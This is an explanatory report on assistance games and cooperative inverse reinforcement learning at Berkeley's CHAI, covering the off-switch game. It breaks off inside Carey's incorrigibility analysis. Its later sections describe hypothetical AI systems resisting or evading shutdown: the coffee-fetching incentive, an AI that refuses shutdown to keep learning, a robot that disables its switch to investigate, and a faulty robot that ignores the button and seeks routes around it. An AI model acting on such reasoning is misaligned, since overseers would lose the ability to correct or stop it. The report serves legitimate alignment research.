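# Assistance games and intent alignment at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2020 and after

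## The Berkeley center and the problem of telling a machine what we want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in 2016 as a precise statement of the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that act on the aims of the people they serve. One of the four, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley that year. From 2018 a different description of the problem, now called intent alignment, gained ground. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI, helped spread the idea.

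The two descriptions sound much alike. To see how they differ, a reader needs some concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns which behaviour earns it the most reward.

### Agents, rewards and beliefs

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner or a person. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected discounted total.

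A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once someone has specified all five components, finding the optimal policy is a computational problem, though it may be infeasible to solve for large cases.

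Nothing in the computation tests whether the reward function is sensible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The designers of a vacuum robot reward it for the action of cleaning up dirt, so the optimal policy is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. Suppose that cleaning earns 1, dumping earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that cleans once and stops collects 1, while a robot that cleans on every other step collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. A more capable optimiser would only find this policy sooner. Russell later used the name "standard model" for AI built to optimise a fixed objective given in advance.

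In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent can see what state it is in. In the partially observed version (usually shortened to POMDP) it cannot. It receives observations that depend on the hidden state, and it holds a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it revises the belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

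The agent updates its belief by working out which states the world has probably moved to, then weighting each one by how well it accounts for the observation. It then chooses its actions based on that belief.

In the case that matters here, the hidden part of the state is a person's preference. For example, a household robot might serve a drink each morning without knowing whether its owner, Ann, prefers coffee or tea. It starts at even odds and assumes that a coffee lover makes herself coffee on 90% of mornings and a tea lover does so on 20%. After it sees Ann make coffee once, its belief that she prefers coffee rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. After it sees her make coffee a second time, its belief rises to 95%.

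Now suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking Ann, who answers truthfully, subtracts 0.1. At even odds, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the optimal robot asks. It still asks when it is 82% sure she wants coffee, but at 95% it pours the coffee without asking. Both behaviours follow from maximising expected value, so neither has to be programmed separately.

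### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The robot's inference from Ann's mornings is a very small case of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that suits a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell studied the problem for Markov decision processes. They characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms for the inference.

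*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. The most trivial gives every state a reward of zero, which makes all behaviour optimal, including Ann's. Some early methods chose a single candidate by a rule of thumb. Others, closer to the drinks example, put a prior probability on each possible reward function and updated it as evidence came in.

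Inferring a preference from behaviour also requires a human model, which is an assumption about how the two are connected. In the drinks example, the model consists of two numbers, the 90% and the 20%. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning made the much stronger assumption that the person acts optimally. A weaker assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "noisily expert", is that the person picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

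A robot with a wrong model of human behavior can become confident in a wrong conclusion about what a person wants. Suppose that Ann loves tea but keeps the tin on a shelf she can no longer reach. She makes coffee every day, and the robot grows surer each day that she prefers coffee. More observation of the same kind will not help. This is usually called misspecification, meaning that the machine's model does not allow for the true reward or for the way the person actually behaves. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists more ordinary difficulties, including the methods' sensitivity to prior knowledge and the steep growth in computation as problems get larger.

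Even if the inference succeeds and the robot learns Ann's reward function, making the robot maximise that function gives the wrong result. Ann's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The function that explains her behaviour rewards whichever agent has it for getting coffee, so the robot would be rewarded for getting coffee itself. At best, it would fill a cup it has no use for. If only one cup were left, it would have a reason to reach it before Ann did.

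They thought this flaw was easy to fix by giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*. Learning about her reward function should then make the robot better at pursuing that objective. They thought another flaw was harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that Ann makes her coffee as efficiently as she would with nobody watching, so it doesn't allow for her explaining the steps or showing the robot where she keeps the spare beans. To address both flaws, they proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which the human and the robot share one reward function that only the human knows.

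### The center and its people

Inverse reinforcement learning was on CHAI's list of topics from the beginning. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, supported the launch with $5,555,550 over five years, partly in the hope that an academic center at a major university would help establish AI safety as a research field. Its account of the grant lists "value alignment" through inverse reinforcement learning, from sources such as text and video, as a possible topic. Other topics on the list concern expected difficulties: value functions that depend on half-defined terms such as "health" and "death", the inconsistency of human beings, and trade-offs between people. Russell said that having robot designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster", in a statement quoted at the launch in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design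 Robots That Can Learn*. Instead, robots would observe people and learn from them.

When the center opened, Russell described its main purpose as making sure that AI systems are beneficial to humans. The longer version, still on CHAI's *About* page in 2026, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". The reason given there is a problem of control: machines may come to surpass people across a wide range of objectives, people cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible harm. In a progress report, CHAI (2022) explained "provably beneficial" systems as ones that humans can still control even as the systems approach or exceed human-level decision-making. On its 2026 home page, CHAI speaks of "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles" and, as in the vacuum robot example, traces the problem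 to the objectives themselves. It says that current AI maximises some proxy for value, such as clicks or dollars, and that nobody knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem.

Besides Russell, five members of the center recur in this report. Their dates come from CHAI's *Our People*. Christiano, who was not a member, is introduced after them. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, works on robots that have to coordinate with the people around them. Pieter Abbeel, also a professor at Berkeley, became known for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from a person's demonstrations; his algorithms enabled helicopters to perform aerobatics. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell together supervised Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, who was a doctoral student from 2013 to 2020 and later took a post at MIT.

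Rohin Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year because he had become convinced that safe AI mattered. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of other people's research, which helped spread his way of classifying the field's ideas. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, his dissertation starts from the idea that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an AI system could infer some of their preferences from the state in which it finds the world. He then joined DeepMind's technical safety team. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and research scientist at the center, was previously a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation devoted to AI risk.

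Christiano also came from Berkeley, but from its theory group, where he took his doctorate, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He led the research behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which used a simple form of reward learning. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, a program fitted a reward function to their choices, and the agent trained on that function. Christiano finished the doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In September 2026 he announced, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

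### The texts and the three contrasts

The argument between the two descriptions runs through a fairly small number of texts, several of them blog posts.

- 2016: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, defines the assistance game with one human and one robot.
- 2017: *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four, asks when a robot that is uncertain about human preferences will let a person switch it off.
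- 2018: Christiano publishes his definition of intent alignment.
- 2018–2019: Shah edits and partly writes a series of essays on value learning.
- 2019: Russell's book *Human Compatible* presents the center's approach to a general audience, and Shah reviews it.
- Mid-2020: Researchers debate in public what the center's agenda had been.
- 2020: Shah and colleagues argue that assistance is better than reward learning.
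- 2025: *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, applies deep learning to an assistance game far larger than the early examples.

Three contrasts recur in these texts. Readers, and occasionally the participants, have confused them with one another because the word "assistance" appears in two of them.

Assistance and intent alignment are two descriptions of the goal. An assistance game specifies who knows what and whose reward counts. Intent alignment requires only that the AI be trying to do what its operator wants, without specifying how the AI is designed.

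Assistance and reward learning are two ways to use human feedback. Reward learning first fits a reward function to the feedback, then trains or plans to maximise that function. An assistance agent uses a single policy to learn and act, so it can ask a question halfway through a job if the answer is worth the interruption.

Ambitious and narrow value learning differ in how much of a person's values the machine learns. Ambitious value learning aims to learn them well enough that a machine could optimise them without further correction and produce a good outcome. Narrow value learning stays within a limited domain and includes learning a person's subgoals and instrumental aims, such as having clean cups in the cupboard before breakfast.

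## The 2016 paper that defined the assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed inverse reinforcement learning by making the person a player in a game with the robot. She knows about the robot, shares its payoff, and can choose her actions partly to give it information. Most of what is new in the paper follows from that change.

### The parts of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a list of things that someone has to specify before play can start:

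M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The superscripts H and R mark the human and the robot, and the R that stands beside Θ is the reward function.

- S is the set of world states. Both players can see which state they are in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets may differ.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′, given the present state and both players' actions.
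- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. A parameter θ is whatever pins down the human's preferences, such as the label "coffee" or a list of weights. Only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, one number that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters. Both players know it, and it supplies the robot's prior belief about θ.
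- γ is the discount factor.

The human's policy takes θ and the history of states and actions as input and gives her next action. The robot's policy takes only the history. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected discounted reward, averaged over P₀. The robot receives the reward, but its policy does not take it as input. If it did, the robot could often work out θ from its rewards.

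In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game. The aim was to extend the Markov decision process only as much as needed to include a second actor who does not know the objective.

The idea of treating help as planning with a hidden goal predates the 2016 paper. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that observes a person and plans without seeing her goal. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli named this model the hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. In a 2014 journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had the assistant count all rewards from the person's point of view, so the problem of a robot wanting coffee for itself does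 not arise. They also tested their assistants with people in two game-like computer environments and found that the assistants substantially reduced the users' work.

Fern and colleagues' model differs from CIRL in how it treats the human's policy. Their tuple includes this policy, π, as a given. It need not be a good policy, and it depends only on the person's goal and the present state. In a CIRL game, the human's policy is one of the two policies to solve for, so she can change her behaviour because a robot is learning from it.

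### A round of play

Formally, both players choose their actions at the same time. The game between Ann and her household robot is easier to follow if they take turns, which the formalism also allows, since a player can have a single do-nothing action while the other moves.

Before the first round, chance draws a starting state and a parameter from P₀. Ann learns the parameter, which says that she prefers tea. The robot knows only the prior, here even odds of coffee and tea. Then Ann acts, the robot sees what she did, and it revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

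b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

The robot gives each candidate θ more or less weight according to how likely a person with that preference would have been to act as Ann did. The formula is shorter than the general one for a partially observed problem (a POMDP) because θ never changes during the game. The next state also adds no information about θ, since it depends only on the present state and the two actions.

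The robot then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward under its new belief, counting both what the action achieves and what the robot expects to learn from Ann afterwards. Both players receive the reward, the world moves to its next state, and a new round begins.

The factor πᴴ in the formula is the human model. In the earlier drinks example, someone supplied its two numbers, but in a CIRL game they come from solving the game. If Ann prefers tea and knows that the robot will make her drinks from now on, she has a reason to make tea today even if coffee would be easier. If tea lovers always make tea, coffee lovers always make coffee, and the robot expects this, it can learn which she prefers from a single morning.

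### Two players, one planning problem

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard. When cooperating agents hold private information, each generally has to track what the others know and what they believe about its own knowledge. The general problem is called a decentralised POMDP, and the general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

A CIRL game avoids the worst of this because only θ is private. Both players see every state and every action, and the human knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore borrow a device from the theory of decentralised control, an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a table listing an action for every possible θ, such as one action if she prefers tea and another if she prefers coffee. The human takes the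 action listed for her own θ. Since the coordinator knows the table, it can draw the same inference from her action as the robot does.

The coordinator is a single agent facing a single hidden quantity, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. Every pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy with the same expected reward (the paper's first theorem). An optimal POMDP policy needs no information about the past beyond the current belief, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state and the robot's belief, with the human also using θ.

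NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, made four referees' reports public, and one of the referees called the proof wrong or unclear. A coordinator's action includes a table of instructions for the human, which the robot cannot carry out. In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) spells out the answer, which is that each player runs a copy of the coordinator and performs its own part of the action.

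The reduction makes an optimal pair computable in principle, since algorithms for POMDPs already exist, but the computation is still hard. Fern and Tadepalli proved that even the hidden-goal problem, where the person's policy is given, is PSPACE-complete when every action has only one possible outcome. No efficient algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. The coordinator also has to choose among |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| tables. In a cooking game from the dissertation, a person and a robot assemble a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. Each can add one of the three ingredients or do nothing, so each has four actions. With two recipes there are 4² = 16 tables and, combined with the robot's four actions, 64 choices at each step. With ten recipes there would be more than four million choices.

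Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed the tables from the search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Because the human knows θ and sees the state, a program can compute her best reply to a given robot plan separately for each θ. Hadfield-Menell reports that with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. These problems are still small, and games of a more realistic size were solved only later, with deep learning.

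### Why a watched person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship learning as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the person demonstrates, followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. In this game, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to one particular human policy, which they call demonstration by expert. The expert chooses actions that maximize her immediate reward, without considering what the robot will infer from them. They ask whether the person should demonstrate this way.

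In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. After the person's move, the robot gets no more information about θ, so its best policy is to act as though θ equalled the mean of its current belief.

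An expert demonstrator makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1. Under the expert policy she makes two staples, the robot adds 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 46.9 at 0.51 apiece. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The mixed demonstration is better whenever 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she behaves this way, so neither player can gain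 by deviating. No such equilibrium in this game includes the expert policy, which proves the theorem that there are apprenticeship games in which a person who understands the learner should not demonstrate what she would do alone.

The theorem does not quantify the benefit of teaching, which is small in this example. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's demonstrations lead to a total of 69, and the teacher's add about 0.27 to that. Another NIPS referee asked whether the effect arises only because the person and the robot have different actions. It does in this example, where the mixed demonstration is useful because the robot can produce 100 items if it splits its output but only 90 if it specialises. If the robot had the person's three options instead, splitting would never be strictly better than specialising, so she would have nothing to signal.

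### The grid experiment

In the paper's experiment, the two players have the same moves and the effect is much larger. The setting is a grid with a robot in the middle. In the first half of the game, a simulated human drives the robot by remote control while the robot learns. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of features, each of which is highest at one location and fades with distance. The robot knows these locations and has to learn the weights, which make up θ.

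The robot learns by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that in effect looks for a reward under which a person would, on average, pick up the same feature totals as the demonstrated path. A teacher can exploit this. She works out the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect from someone with her preferences, then chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

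The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes feature totals φ(τ) that would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between the two. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond that square's location. The teacher instead visits both areas of high reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random reward parameters and ran the expert and the teacher on each, with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. They also measured the KL divergence between the robot's predicted distribution of paths and the true one, and how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones. The teacher did better than the expert on every measure. The paper shows the averages in a chart, and Hadfield-Menell gives the numbers.

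| Demonstrator | Features | Regret | KL divergence | Error in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| Teacher | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 10 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Teacher | 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, teaching cut the robot's regret by 73% but the error in its reward estimates by only 13%, so the robot acted much better even though most of that error remained.

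A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expects the demonstration to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different rewards predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show it which of them is correct.

The experiment used 500 reward functions and no human participants. The "human" was a program that knew which learning algorithm the robot ran and computed a good response to it, so the experiment measured how much teaching could help if people did it well. One NIPS referee wanted evidence from real data. Another asked whether the expert did badly because it had only one path in which to show everything. This is plausible, since an expert that started from several places would have had more chances to reveal the second peak.

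The later cooking game is similar. When the robot interprets the person as if she were acting alone, the pair fails to make the right meal up to half the time. In the optimal solution, they always succeed by using a code. A person who wants tomato soup starts with the tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, but a robot that knows the code can infer from it which recipe to follow.

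### What the model takes for granted

That code works only if both players know it. The coordinator in the reduction fixes both policies in advance, which would mean programming the person as well as the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is infeasible in reality. There also isn't always a single best code. Hadfield-Menell shows that a game can have several optimal pairs of policies in which the robot interprets the same human action in opposite ways. It can also have stable pairs that neither player can improve on alone, even though a better pair exists. On AXRP, Filan raised the extreme case of a person with a keyboard, where one solution is for her to type out her reward function and then do nothing. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and called such solutions very informative but brittle. If the robot decodes the message by a different rule from the one she used, there is no limit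 to how bad the result can be. Plain demonstration conveys less information, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want.

This assumes a known model of the human. The robot needs the human's policy, πᴴ, to update its beliefs, and in an optimal pair that policy is itself optimal. Malik and colleagues relaxed the demand for rationality by letting the human choose poor actions with some probability, but their algorithm still needs to know how her choices depend on the value of her options. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same point about earlier work on assistance, including CIRL, which could handle a person's biases if the designer knew them beforehand. In that paper, the assistant keeps beliefs about the biases as well.

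The reward parameter, θ, is also fixed for the whole game, and the human knows it from the first move. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell observed that it is hard to defend both assumptions at once. If θ stands for how someone feels from day to day, she may well know it, but it changes. If it stands for what would be good for her overall, it may stay the same, but it is doubtful that she knows it, and its connection to her behaviour may be complicated. His example was a visitor from a society with neither tea nor coffee, whose first choice of drink is no evidence of what she likes. He and others, including Lawrence Chan, later studied a version of the game in which the human learns her own preferences by trying things.

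The game has only one human. The paper mentions a group of people with competing objectives as a possible extension but doesn't develop it, and this omission became contentious in 2020.

The true θ has to lie in Θ, and if it doesn't, the reward is misspecified too. As Filan noted in the interview, Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. Hadfield-Menell thought that missing features were the more pressing half of the problem. A social network measures how much people engage with it but not how much they regret doing so, and if regret appears nowhere in Θ, observing people for longer won't add it.

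Last, the robot in the game pursues the human's reward. In economics, an employee may work against an employer because he has his own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that with machines, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could write down the right reward function could program it in. The question of whether a trained system would pursue its training objective is now usually called the inner alignment problem, and it cannot be expressed in a CIRL game.

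### What the game specifies

Once the tuple is specified, "the best possible assistant" has an exact meaning, which is the robot's policy in an optimal pair of policies. Under that policy the robot asks, waits or acts according to the value of each option, as the drinks robot did. What it learns depends on what it can do. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a robot whose actions all concern computer chip design will learn the preferences relevant to chips, while one that can act anywhere has reason to learn about everything. The same definition therefore covers both narrow and ambitious value learning, and the difference between them depends on the robot's actions and surroundings.

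The ideal assistant does not have to learn exactly what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but none of their theorems establishes convergence. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.1 and a person with θ = 0.4 both make two staples, so the robot treats both as though θ were about 0.22 and makes 90 staples, which is the right choice for either person.

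A CIRL game defines optimal behavior for an assistant but doesn't explain how to build one, much as the rules of chess define perfect play but don't explain how to write a chess program. The designer still has to find Θ and a prior, obtain a human model that fits actual people, and get a machine to approximate the optimal policy in a world far too large to solve. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk from advanced AI, because the methods then available for tracking uncertainty about objectives were not good enough for systems capable of posing that risk.

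## The off-switch game and whether uncertainty keeps a machine deferential

Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the objective once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-authors used the word "corrigible" for an AI that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. They looked for a way to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

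*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would leave its off switch alone simply because it was unsure what the human wanted.

### Acting, waiting and switching off

Suppose Ann's robot finds a box of old papers and is considering sending it for recycling. If the papers are rubbish, she will be glad of the space. If they are her mother's letters, she will be distraught. Write u for what the action is worth to her. Ann knows u, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

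- It can act at once, bypassing Ann, which is worth u.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. Ann then either lets it go ahead, which is worth u, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational Ann lets the robot go ahead if u is positive and switches it off if u is negative, so waiting is worth max(u, 0). That is never less than u and never less than 0, so waiting is at least as good as either alternative whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that u might be positive and might be negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

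Δ = min{ E[u | u > 0] · P(u > 0), E[−u | u < 0] · P(u < 0) }

If the robot would otherwise have acted, it gains the second quantity, the harm Ann prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, it gains the first, the good she permits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is whether u is positive, which the robot learns from Ann's choice.

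The argument depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence about u, the action's value to her. If a random event such as lightning controlled the switch instead, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's expected value, and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, so a robot sometimes should not offer them the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not tell whether anything was wrong with its driving.

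A made-up example shows how the robot weighs its confidence against the human's reliability. Suppose the recycling is worth +10 to Ann with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she rightly allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it. Waiting is therefore worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the robot waits if 10p − 10e exceeds 20p − 10, which is true whenever e is below 1 − p.

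| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting if Ann never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

At 60% confidence, the robot defers to Ann even if she is wrong two times in five. At 95%, it defers only if she is wrong less than one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot that is certain defers only to someone who never errs.

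The example gives Ann the same error rate whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, whose mistakes become rarer as they become more costly, so the robot has more reason to defer on grave matters. For a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choice follows u. The second is the expected utility that her interventions would lose if they were independent of u. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's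 choice to five statistics.

A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it very unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this also made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

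The model also assumes that asking Ann carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions depend on this assumption. In the table, when the robot is 99% confident, waiting for a perfect Ann gains only 0.1, so if interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot goes ahead without her. The drinks robot stopped asking about coffee at 95% confidence for the same reason.

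### Fully updated deference

As a robot learns about Ann, it usually becomes more confident and tolerates less human error. Suppose it starts at even odds on whether to recycle the papers, then gets pieces of evidence for recycling, each as strong as one morning's coffee-making in the drinks example. If Ann errs 10% of the time, the robot waits for her after the first piece of evidence but acts without her after the second.

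Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Rohin Shah summarised it in the 2019 newsletter issue in which he reviewed Russell's *Human Compatible*. The machine gathers information until it cannot reduce its uncertainty any further. It then maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, as the robot in the office-supplies game did after its one demonstration. That amounts to maximising a single known function, so the machine has the usual reasons to disable its switch. The problem does not arise in the off-switch game because the human has yet to decide whether to switch the machine off.

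Yudkowsky's argument also gives the machine a reason to resist shutdown before it has finished learning. Scott Alexander illustrated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) with an AI that assigns equal probability to humans wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules them out. It expects a mixture of the other two products to achieve half of the possible value, whereas accepting shutdown would let people pursue what they really want, which may well be worth more. Shutdown compares even better if a million possibilities remain instead of two. But the AI expects to do best by refusing shutdown, finding out which product people want, and then making it.

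Suppose the robot in the recycling example can also disable its switch and learn the sign of u without Ann, say by reading the papers, and that doing so lowers its payoff by c. Investigating is then worth 10p − c, while waiting for Ann is worth 10p − 10e. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot prefers to investigate whenever c is less than 0.5. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the only source of information about u. They acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

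How bad this is depends on what the machine believes when it finishes learning. If it has correctly concluded that the papers are rubbish, Ann loses nothing when it ignores a mistaken press of the switch. In Alexander's story, though, people want neither paperclips nor staples, and the AI can consider only hypotheses about office supplies. Once it has asked people their favourite colour and heard that it is red, it has no questions left.

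### A reward function with the wrong sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which the robot's model of the human's reward contains a programming error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, supported the work.

In these games the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot computes the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ without knowing that anything is wrong.

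The faulty robot values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the resulting loss averages 2.5 per game over all games. No game can earn more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has chosen the risky option. The faulty robot ignores the button. Learning more about θ would not help, since a robot that correctly inferred θ = 1 from the shutdown order would have more reason to continue. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply, because it requires the robot's beliefs about the reward to be correct.

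Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey any shutdown order. The human can recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the robot can find a route on which nobody can press the button, because the faulty robot will take it. Carey considers two repairs:

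- The designers can reward the robot heavily for shutting down. But then the working robots shut down as well, and the game is worth nothing.
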